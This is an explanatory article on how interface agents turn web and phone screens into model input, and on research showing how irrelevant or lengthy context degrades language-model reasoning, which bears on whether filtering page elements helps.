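# Filtering interface elements before prompting a language model

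## What an interface agent reads before it acts

An interface agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software through its screens. It clicks, types and scrolls on a website, phone or desktop, roughly as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as changing a delivery address, and the agent works out the steps. Screen automation is much older than language models. It used to run on scripts and fixed rules, mostly for software testing and repetitive office work. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how those scripts needed frequent repair by hand as layouts and workflows changed.

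A language model can handle a screen that nobody prepared it for, but the screen first has to become input for the model. Most screens contain a lot that is unrelated to the task, such as menus, offers, old orders and footer links. Each button, link, text field or piece of text on a screen is an interface element, and a filter is any step that removes some of these elements before the model reads the page. Many agent builders use filters. Filtering was originally necessary because early models could not take in a whole page. It is now mostly optional, and whether it is a good choice depends on the reason for filtering.

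### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The program captures the current screen in some form, and this capture is the observation. It then builds a prompt from the user's task, the observation and some record of the earlier steps. The acting model, meaning the language model that chooses the next move, answers with an action such as clicking a button. The browser or phone carries out the action, and the program captures the new screen. The loop repeats until the acting model ends the task or reaches the step limit. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) allowed 15 steps in *Read More, Think More*.

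Slightly simplified, their formal version of one step is

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid I, o_t, h_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the acting model, $I$ the task instruction, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, $h_t$ the history of earlier observations and actions, and $a_t$ the action the model outputs. A filter $f$ processes each captured observation before it enters the prompt, so the acting model receives $f(o_t)$ instead of $o_t$. This shortens the prompt without changing the page in the browser.

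In *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a small language model scores every element on the page against the task and the actions so far, and a larger model then chooses its action from a short list of the best-scoring elements. The interaction history can also be trimmed. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps the model's earlier replies but only the latest observation, since several full pages at once can overflow the model's input or confuse it.

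A filter's mistakes are hard to repair later in the same step because of how most text-based agents handle grounding, which means turning an intended action into an operation on a particular element. The program numbers every element, and the acting model names the number of the one it wants. In an example from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the page text lists an "Add to Cart" button under 1582, and the model presses it by answering with a click on 1582. The paper points out that this turns the choice of an element into a classification problem with *n* possible answers. If the filter has dropped the right element, the right answer is no longer among the *n*, and the acting model can't recover it by reasoning.

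### One page in three forms

For example, an agent might be given the task "change delivery address" on a small account page. Near the top is the text "Delivery address 12 Mill Road", with an "Edit" button beside it. Further down are a "Track delivery" link under Orders and a "Change language" link under Settings. The agent should press "Edit", even though it is the only one of the three controls whose label shares no word with the task.

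Web pages arrive as HTML, and the browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements and attributes, the Document Object Model or DOM. Written out again as text, the row with the address might look like this:

```
<div class="acct-card acct-card--addr" id="c7">
  <div class="acct-card__row u-flex u-between">
    <p class="acct-card__text" bid="14">Delivery address 12 Mill Road</p>
    <div class="acct-card__actions">
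      <button type="button" class="btn btn--sm btn--quiet"
              data-track="addr_edit_open" bid="17">
        <svg class="icon" aria-hidden="true"></svg>
        <span class="btn__label">Edit</span>
      </button>
    </div>
  </div>
</div>
```

An agent would use the `bid` numbers for grounding. BrowserGym, a widely used framework for running web agents, adds them. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework. Nearly everything else in those twelve lines concerns styling, layout or the site's usage statistics.

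Browsers also keep a shorter tree for screen readers and other assistive software. This accessibility tree lists mainly the role, name and state of each element. In it the address row shrinks to two lines (14 and 17 below), and the whole page fits in seven:

```
10  heading  "Your account"
14  text     "Delivery address 12 Mill Road"
17  button   "Edit"             clickable
21  heading  "Orders"
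23  link     "Track delivery"   clickable
30  heading  "Settings"
32  link     "Change language"  clickable
```

Real pages can shrink far more than this toy example. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of accessibility tree. Vardanyan, who runs a company that sells a browser agent, also describes where the tree fails. Many sites leave buttons without a name, or put help text at the far end of the page without linking it to its field. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their content on a canvas, so it does not appear as separate elements in either tree.

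The accessibility tree already acts as a filter, and it can lose things that matter. BrowserGym deletes every wrapper element that has no properties of its own. In the HTML above, a wrapper groups the address with its button, but in the list, "Edit" is just the line after the address. That does no harm here, but if the page had a second "Edit" button for a payment card, the acting model would have to infer from the order of the lines which button belongs to which item. *Region4Web* (2026) changes the BrowserGym rule for this reason and keeps a wrapper if at least two of its branches contain something visible, as they do in the address row.

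The third form is a picture. An agent whose model accepts images can work from a plain screenshot, but then the model has to say where on the screen to click, and small targets make that unreliable. A common remedy is to draw numbered marks over the clickable elements before the model gets the image:

```
Your account

Delivery address 12 Mill Road     |1 Edit|

Orders
|2 Track delivery|

Settings
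|3 Change language|
```

The model answers "click 1", and the program looks up which DOM element carries mark 1. A marked screenshot shows that "Edit" is right beside the address, which the text forms mostly lose. Vardanyan found that it works well with a few clickable elements but fails on something like a calendar of tiny date cells, where the marks overlap until the image is unreadable.

### How large real pages are

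Most evidence about filters comes from a few public benchmarks, and these also give an idea of the size of the problem.

- Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks that people proposed and demonstrated on 137 real websites, with an average of 1,135 elements per page and 7.3 actions per task.
- WebLINX, by Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024), in *WebLINX*, has 2,337 expert demonstrations on 155 real websites in which a user and a human navigator talk as they go, with an average of 1,775 elements per page and 43 turns.
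- WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a GitLab code site and a content-management system, and checks whether the result is right.
- WorkArena has 33 kinds of office task, such as sorting lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment, on the business platform ServiceNow.
- AndroidWorld, by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, has 116 tasks across 20 real Android apps, again with a program that checks the outcome.

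Mind2Web and WebLINX are recordings, so they score a model mainly on whether each step matches what the human did. WebArena, WorkArena and AndroidWorld run live software and count finished tasks. The two kinds of score are not comparable. One of the Mind2Web models got 52.0% of steps right on the easiest of the three test sets but completed only 5.2% of the tasks, because one wrong step fails the whole task. The first scores on the live benchmarks were also low. The best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41% on WebArena, against 78.24% for people, and the first AndroidWorld score was 30.6%. These scores are now out of date. On part of OSWorld 2.1, a newer test of computer use, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 89.3%.

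Language models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Mind2Web page averages 44,402 tokens of HTML, according to *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024). WorkArena pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, even after Drouin and colleagues removed scripts, styles and empty elements. Input size depends heavily on the form in which the agent receives the page. When Enomoto and colleagues ran agents on WorkArena, the average input per step was 56,653 tokens with HTML and 6,720 with the accessibility tree. The share kept, meaning the size of the reduced input divided by the size of the original, was therefore about 12%, before any filtering based on the task. Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised the average to only 7,446 tokens.

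Phone screens are smaller but still crowded. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 56 elements per screenshot in AITW (Android in the Wild, a large set of recorded phone tasks) and 180 in a similar dataset, AndroidControl. On average, the region containing the correct click covers about 2% of the screen. The rest of the screen can still help the agent choose where to click. For example, the text "Delivery address 12 Mill Road" isn't clickable, but it can be the only evidence that "Edit" is the right button.

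### Three reasons to filter

Papers on filtering usually give some mixture of three reasons for it: the page does not fit in the model's context window, it costs too much to process, or it misleads the model. Each reason needs different evidence, and only the third gives grounds to expect that filtering will improve the agent's performance when the whole page would fit.

The original reason was the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. In 2024 Drouin and colleagues tested models with windows of 8,000, 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, and capped the prompt at 40,000 even for the largest. The HTML of a WorkArena page would have filled that limit at best and exceeded it twelve times over at worst, so they used the accessibility tree instead. When the tree was also too long, they cut it from the end until it fitted. This is also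 a filter, but a crude one, because it selects elements only by how near they are to the top of the page. On the account page it would cut "Change language" first, which does no harm, but on a page that listed addresses last it would remove the button the agent needs.

That limit has since risen considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of them for input, and the largest WorkArena page fits easily. For a single page and a leading model of late 2026, window size is therefore no longer much of a reason to filter. It still matters when an agent keeps the HTML of every page it has visited. At the WorkArena average, the agent would reach about 850,000 tokens by the fifteenth step, and with the largest pages it would run out of room at the second. Smaller models with smaller windows also remain in use.

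Cost remains a stronger reason to filter. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so at the WorkArena averages a step costs about 57 cents with HTML and 7 cents with the accessibility tree, or about $8.50 and $1 over fifteen steps. These figures are rough because models split text into tokens differently. Above 272,000 input tokens the rate doubles, so reading a 500,000-token page once costs $10. Claude Fable 5.2 is slightly cheaper, at $8 per million. Both companies charge far less for cached text, which helps with instructions that repeat at every step but presumably helps less with a page that has just changed.

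Processing full pages adds delay as well as cost. Lù and colleagues wanted an agent that could hold a conversation while it browsed, and argued that the language models of the time could not process entire pages in real time even if the pages fitted in their context. In December 2025, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) still excluded full HTML because it used far more tokens, which raised the cost and quickly filled the context of many models. These are good reasons to filter, but they are about saving money and time, so someone who accepts them should be content with a filter that leaves the success rate unchanged or even lowers it slightly.

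The remaining reason is that irrelevant content makes the model reason worse. A distractor is content that the task does not need and that can lead the model to a wrong answer or action. On the account page, "Track delivery" and "Change language" are the obvious distractors because each repeats a word of the task. If the agent follows one of them, it lands on a page about parcels or languages and has to detect the mistake and navigate back, which leaves fewer steps for the task.

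Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which it calls "context rot". The warning covers models with windows of a million tokens. Enomoto and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on web agents, say that input reduction stayed dominant after long windows arrived because long inputs harm reasoning.

The early evidence from agents themselves that extra text distracts them is thin. Drouin and colleagues noticed that extra material in the prompt seemed to overwhelm their weaker models, and they suspected distraction. With a longer description of the available actions, the success rate of Llama 3 fell from 59.8% to 55.5% on MiniWoB, a set of toy web tasks, and from 20.0% to 17.6% on WorkArena. The WorkArena difference is within the margin of error, and the context limit could account for some of it, since a longer prompt meant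 that more of the page was cut off at the end. The MiniWoB result is cleaner because those pages are tiny, but the added text described actions rather than page content. Two years later, Enomoto and colleagues found that several strong models did better with the full HTML than with the accessibility tree.

Of the three reasons for filtering, the claim that irrelevant material misleads the model's reasoning is therefore the one that needs testing. A fair test must rule out the other two reasons, so the full page must fit in the context window, cost must be ignored, and the two runs must differ only in whether they include the irrelevant material. If the model does better without that material, then including it was harmful.

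## How irrelevant statements change a model's reasoning

Maria pays $8 for a bar of French soap that lasts her two months. How much will she spend on soap in a year? She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. Adding that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months doesn't change the answer, because it has nothing to do with the soap.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a model solved a problem correctly, then got it wrong in three ways when an irrelevant sentence was added. When it reasoned step by step, it multiplied $8 by 12 and got $96, as if a bar lasted one month. When it first split the problem into smaller questions, it wrote that Maria buys a bar every ten months and got $960. When it wrote a short program, it counted 24 bars a year and got $192. Only the $960 answer uses the number from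 the irrelevant sentence, but the sentence seems to have disrupted the other two calculations as well.

A word problem like this is a fair test of distraction because it is short and its two versions differ only in the irrelevant sentence.

### One useless sentence

Shi and colleagues built a test set called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). From GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, they picked 100 that take two to seven steps and that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve. They added one irrelevant sentence just before the question, varying whether it was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. This gave 58,052 problems, of which they used a sample of 4,000.

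The table gives the percentage of correct answers from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Prompting method | Original problems | One irrelevant sentence added | Added, with an instruction to ignore it | Added, majority vote of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Write a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |

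The extra sentence's topic affected accuracy most. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was not. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence used a name connected to the problem (68.3% against 76.6%), while the size of the number made less difference (70.2% against 74.6%). The model was also inconsistent, solving only 6 of the 100 original problems with every extra sentence tested.

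The majority vote, known as self-consistency, recovered most of the loss. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could still solve nearly all of them, but less reliably. The instruction, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," recovered about a quarter of the loss with step-by-step prompting and did not lower accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems. Showing the model a solved example that contained a distractor helped about as much. On this evidence, such an instruction is a weak remedy for an agent, though it requires far fewer resources than a filter and can't delete anything.

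Some of the measured drop may come from how the team chose the problems. At least one method had already solved each of them, so almost any change to the wording could lose more correct answers than it gained. This selection would not explain why on-topic sentences lowered accuracy so much more than off-topic ones.

### More distractors and longer reasoning

GSM-IC adds only one sentence, whereas a web page has hundreds of irrelevant elements and a task takes several steps. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls the number of both distractors and reasoning steps.

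A program first generates each problem as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can find an order in which to calculate everything the question needs. This is the solution path, and its length is the reasoning depth. The program then attaches a chosen number of distractors. It may calculate a distractor from quantities on the path, but never the reverse, so the correct answer and the way to reach it stay the same. Finally it turns the graph into sentences and shuffles the useless ones among the rest. Here is one of the easiest problems, in shortened form:

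```
Arts Campus T&T Supermarkets    = 3
Science Park Zion Markets       = Arts Campus T&T Supermarkets + 1
Engineering Campus Zion Markets = Engineering Campus T&T Supermarkets
Question: how many Zion Markets does Science Park have?
```

The answer is 4, and the third line is the distractor. A hard version of the problem has fourteen useless sentences around the two useful ones. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 5, which means that only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3 + 2 equals 0.

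Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways, all of them all-or-nothing:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every dependency it needs and no extraneous quantity, but allows wrong arithmetic.
- Answer accuracy requires only the right final number.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini used the right quantities in the right order but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. The solution passes on the path score and fails on the other two. Answer accuracy is the most lenient score because a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five.

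The team tested six models at depths of two to five steps with one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Step accuracy fell for all six as distractors increased. At depth five, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. These declines occurred even though the prompts included five solved examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which.

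Distractors did more damage in deeper problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate $E$ as roughly a power of the number of distractors $m$, with an exponent that depends on the depth $d$:

$$E(m; d) \propto m^{\delta(d)}$$

Grok-3-Beta's estimated exponent is about 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The exact values are doubtful, because an exponent of 0.49 would make the error almost four times as large at fifteen distractors as at one, whereas the model's step error at depth five only rose from 57% to 81%. The formula suggests that distractors increase error more at greater depth, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

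Distractors should do more harm when a solution takes more steps. At every step the model has to choose what to calculate next and which quantities to use, and each distractor adds a wrong option. If the chance of a mistake is $p$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all $d$ steps right is $(1-p)^d$. Suppose that distractors raise $p$ from 5% to 20%. The chance of a correct solution then drops from 90% to 64% for two steps, and from 77% to 33% for five. If solutions take five independent steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy would fall from 43% to 19% if its reliability at each step fell only from about 84% to 72%. Real steps aren't independent, since a wrong value carries over into everything calculated from it.

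GSM-DC is limited as a measure of distraction in two ways. The tests of the six models start at one distractor, so they don't measure the effect of adding the first one. Adding distractors also makes the problem longer, and length alone can hurt performance.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

To control for length, Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, added clauses of the same length but different content to school word problems. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, solved 95.0% of the problems with no extra clause, 94.1% with a neutral clause without numbers, and 89.8% with a neutral clause containing numbers. Accuracy fell to 78.0% when the same numbers appeared in a clause that seemed relevant to the calculation. Most of the drop therefore came from the clause's apparent relevance.

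They then looked for the fault inside the model, which has 80 layers. They ran it on a problem with a misleading clause, replaced its representation of the question at one layer with the one from the neutral version, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Swaps up to layer 22 restored it fully, but by layer 36 they had almost no effect. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the model chooses its operations between these two points, after it has reduced the story to its structure and before it fills in the numbers. So the misleading clause seems to make the model plan the wrong additions, subtractions or multiplications, which it can then carry out without arithmetic errors.

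### Training the model and leaving the input alone

Instead of filtering out distractors, one can train the model to cope with them. Yang and colleagues trained several versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, each on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of 2 to 15 steps with a different amount of distraction. They tested each version on new problems, including some of 16 to 22 steps. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

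| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, with distractors | 2–15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracted problems and did not reduce it on clean ones. Training with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points and did worse than training with none on the longest ones. These effects are large, but the same program generated the training and test problems, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that program. No version of the model did well on problems longer than those in training.

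For those longer problems, the team added a guided search. The model writes several candidates for the next step, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues only from the best. To train the scoring model, they had a program find the first mistake in each sample solution and mark that step and all later ones as bad. With the best-trained model, the search raised step accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longest problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the others. The search also multiplies the text the model must generate, which is a drawback if the agent is meant to be cheap and fast.

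In later work with larger models, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) also found that the kind of training matters. In *Lost in the Noise*, they tested several remedies on Qwen3-4B, using distractors that resembled the question. The average score over eleven datasets was 24.6 without any remedy and 25.0 with a prompt meant to reduce distraction. Fine-tuning on worked examples lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

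In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) had a model answer with a graph of all the quantities in the problem, each labelled as a distractor or not. A program then calculates only the relevant part. On one set of school problems in Bangla, distractors lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 23.6 points with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Prompting it to write the graph instead, with no training, reduced the drop to 13.1 points. Training then raised overall accuracy but hardly reduced the drop any further (12.0 points). This method is a sort of filter, but the model decides what is irrelevant after reading everything.

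### Whether newer models still have the problem

Irrelevant statements now have little effect on stronger models when the task is a short school math problem. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added increasing amounts of irrelevant but plausible text to 100 GSM8K problems. On a score that gives more weight to the heavier additions, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98.0% to 96.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. Phi4-mini's score did not fall, although it was the weakest of the four on clean problems, so resistance to distraction doesn't depend only on general ability.

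Results on logic problems are similar. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models had to follow a chain of four deductions among irrelevant rules. Most were stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and three still solved every problem with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65% with 64. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 5 to 20 deductions and up to 20 irrelevant rules that share terms with the useful ones. It is the closest recent counterpart to GSM-DC. Accuracy fell as the number of irrelevant rules increased, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on high reasoning effort held up better than the other models.

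Irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy on individual questions while barely changing its average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, because gains on some questions mostly cancelled out losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by up to 12 points for GPT-5.5 and up to 53 for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for chance. The worst-affected questions for one model were almost unrelated to those for another. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. This instability matters more for an agent than the average does, because a gain on one task does not undo a wrong click on another.

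Distractors can also make a model's reasoning longer. In the Bangla tests, Qwen 3 8B wrote roughly 1,900 tokens per answer on the original problems and 3,600 with distractors, and still scored 14 to 18 points lower. Completely unrelated text can instead shorten the reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found this effect even though the written reasoning mentioned the text only briefly and dismissed it. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested something close to a filter for word problems, in which GPT-5 mini extracted the relevant facts and another model reasoned from those alone. The reasoning became shorter and therefore cheaper, while accuracy stayed about the same for all but the smallest model.

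Irrelevant statements affect models' reasoning much less than they did in 2023, at least on average and for strong models. They still affect smaller models, long deductions and individual answers. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the leading ones, and their successors may well do better.

### From word problems to web pages

The arithmetic tests show that irrelevant text can cause a wrong answer, since the two versions of each problem differ only in that text. They also show how a small loss of reliability at each step compounds over a long solution. The same compounding affects an agent that must take seven or more correct actions in a row, although it can sometimes notice a mistake and go back.

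Word-problem experiments provide much less evidence about whether a filter would help than about whether irrelevant text hurts accuracy. The experimenter knows which sentence in a word problem is useless, having added it. Nobody has marked the useless elements on a web page, and some that look disposable are needed, like the address text beside the "Edit" button. The difference between the clean and distracted scores is therefore the gain from a perfect filter. A real filter will sometimes remove something the task needs, and if a strong model loses only a point or two to distraction, a few such mistakes are enough to make its score lower with the filter than without it.

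Pages are also larger and better organised than these problems. GSM-DC tests existing models with at most fifteen distractors, while a Mind2Web page averages over a thousand elements. But a page has headings, roles and positions that help separate the address section from the footer, whereas GSM-DC deliberately shuffles its sentences.

Arithmetic tests may also understate how much irrelevant text harms agents. Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an unrelated chat history before each task. Its score fell from 87.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 74.8% to 40.0% on customer-service tasks that required talking to a shopper and using the shop's software. The second drop was probably larger because an old conversation is easier to confuse with a live one than with a mathematics problem.

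## Why length and resemblance to the task matter separately

A long web page usually has more tokens than a short one, including more that resemble what the agent needs to find. On the account page, fifty footer links about cookies and careers would add length but little that resembles the task, while "Track delivery" adds only two words but does resemble it.

Irrelevant elements may harm a model's performance because they lengthen the prompt or because they resemble the task. Which of these is responsible affects how capable a filter needs to be. Almost any filter can drop the footer, but dropping "Track delivery" is harder because the filter has to work out that the link leads to parcels. Comparing agents on long and short pages can't separate the effects of length and resemblance. The clearest evidence comes from tests of question answering and reasoning, where researchers can change one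 and hold the other fixed.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and made them longer without making them harder. They split each problem into the evidence, which has all the necessary information, and the question. Then they put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They used four tasks:

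- adding up three of 50 variables whose values the evidence lists
- GSM8K word problems, with the worked reasoning steps already in the evidence
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises

A model might fail because it can't find the evidence. The team did a separate run to check this, asking the models to repeat the evidence and the question word for word and counting any deviation as a failure.

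The first filler was a collection of essays. To remove the distraction, the team replaced the essays with blank space. Finally, they hid the filler from the model's attention, so the model could use only the evidence and the question, whose positions were still thousands of tokens apart. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Solved, no filler | Solved, essays | Recited exactly, essays | Solved, blank space | Solved, hidden filler |
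|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96.0 | 11.0 | 83.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 75.5 | 89.0 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 9.7 | 89.2 | 25.6 | 7.3 |

The paper reports drops of 13.9% to 85%. The largest drop, 85 percentage points, was on the variable sums. Llama also recited fewer of those problems exactly, so its retrieval wasn't perfect there. Mistral-7B is a clearer case because it recited 99% of the sums but solved 2%, down from 68%.

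A model can recite the evidence on request and still fail to use it when solving the problem. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model copied out that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, worked out that x2 is also 100, and then answered that the value of x2 was missing. The distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain such failures, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the blank space came before both.

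Larger commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and 1 to 7 points on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The Claude results are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for two tasks.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that also filters the input. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from a new, short prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. On GSM8K problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents. But the method depends on the model reciting the evidence accurately. The team reported no results for the open models on the document questions, because those models retrieved evidence so poorly that the method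 did worse than answering from the full text.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hiding the filler doesn't isolate length, because it leaves a jump of thousands of positions, which never occurs in training. Liu put a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" into as many as 32,000 tokens of text and asked for the code. When the rest was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the random numbers from the model cut its accuracy by 46 points. Blank space can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much blank space.

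Length does very little harm when a model only has to find a statement. Whether it harms reasoning is still an open question, because Liu's MMLU test with neutral text stopped at about 4,000 tokens. The models in the retrieval test were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Of the three fillers Du and colleagues used, the essays are probably the closest to a web page, which is full of real text. However, real text can also distract the model.

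### One attention head with more and more tokens

Extra tokens could do harm even if none of them resembles the answer, because of how a language model's attention heads weight its input. A head compares the current token with every earlier one and gives each a score. It then applies softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights add up to 1 and determine how much of each token's information the head passes on.

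Suppose that one token is needed and *n* others are not, that the others all have the same score, and that the needed token scores *d* higher. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n}$$

With *d* = 5, the weight is about 0.60 for 100 other tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.015 for 10,000. The needed token matches as well as it did before, but nearly all of the weight now goes to clutter. Solving for *d* gives the lead that the token would need:

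$$d = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The lead must equal ln *n* to receive half of the weight. For the average WorkArena page, the required lead is 10.9 with HTML and 8.8 with the much shorter accessibility tree.

In the same formula, a near-match that scores 4 above the clutter takes as much weight as *e*⁴, or about 55, ordinary tokens. Length and resemblance are also connected. If the scores of irrelevant tokens vary, a longer input makes it more likely that one scores high by chance, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

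Trained models may not behave like this idealised head, mainly because the lead can be much larger than 5. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Google's Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 across all heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 in individual heads. A lead of 14.8 would give the needed token over 99% of the weight even among 10,000 others. The lead over a typical token is smaller than these gaps, which are measured from the lowest score.

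The same paper proves that if the gap can't exceed δ, no token's weight can exceed *e*^δ/*n*, so dilution drives every token's weight toward zero as the input grows. A head with the average gap therefore can't put more than half of its weight on any one token once the input passes about 600 tokens. For a head with a gap of 14.8, the same limit applies after about 5 million tokens.

A model also has many attention heads in many layers, so it could find the right part of a page first and the right element later. Some designs replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them has no effect.

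Measurements on trained models partly support the dilution argument. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that accuracy fell along with attention on the target as the context grew. In Liu's tests, the attention left on the right sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much less likely the right answer became, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. These are correlations, since Liu didn't change the attention to test its effect. Dilution is probably one cause among several, because one design in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) kept its attention about equally concentrated at greater lengths and still retrieved poorly.

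### Text that looks like an answer

Much of the research on near-matches concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever searches a collection of documents and puts the best-scoring passages into the prompt. A filter that scores page elements does much the same job on a smaller collection.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a passage is by giving it to a model on its own. The passage doesn't contain the answer, and the prompt tells the model to abstain in that case. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the distracting effect is

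$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{model abstains} \mid q, p)$$

For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a related passage might give the birth date of Lincoln's son. If the model's probability of abstaining is 0.1, the passage's distracting effect is 0.9. The measure needs no second passage for comparison, and it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

The team then put irrelevant passages next to the correct one. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the correct passage alone, 80.1% with an added passage that scored below 0.2, and 75.2% with one that scored above 0.8. Across seven models, the high-scoring passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The team picked these passages for being misleading, so a typical near-match should lower it less.

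Models mostly ranked passages in the same order, but their scores could be far apart. One passage described it as a misconception that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, which gave that film as its answer even with the correct passage in the prompt. The same passage scored 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Resemblance in form alone seems to matter much less. Liu also surrounded the river's code with sentences of the same form, and accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. But most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code, which left nothing in the prompt to show which code was right. In shorter prompts where the other sentences were only about other nouns, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. A second "Edit" button on the account page would be less of a problem,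 as long as the filter keeps the neighbouring text that shows which button is right.

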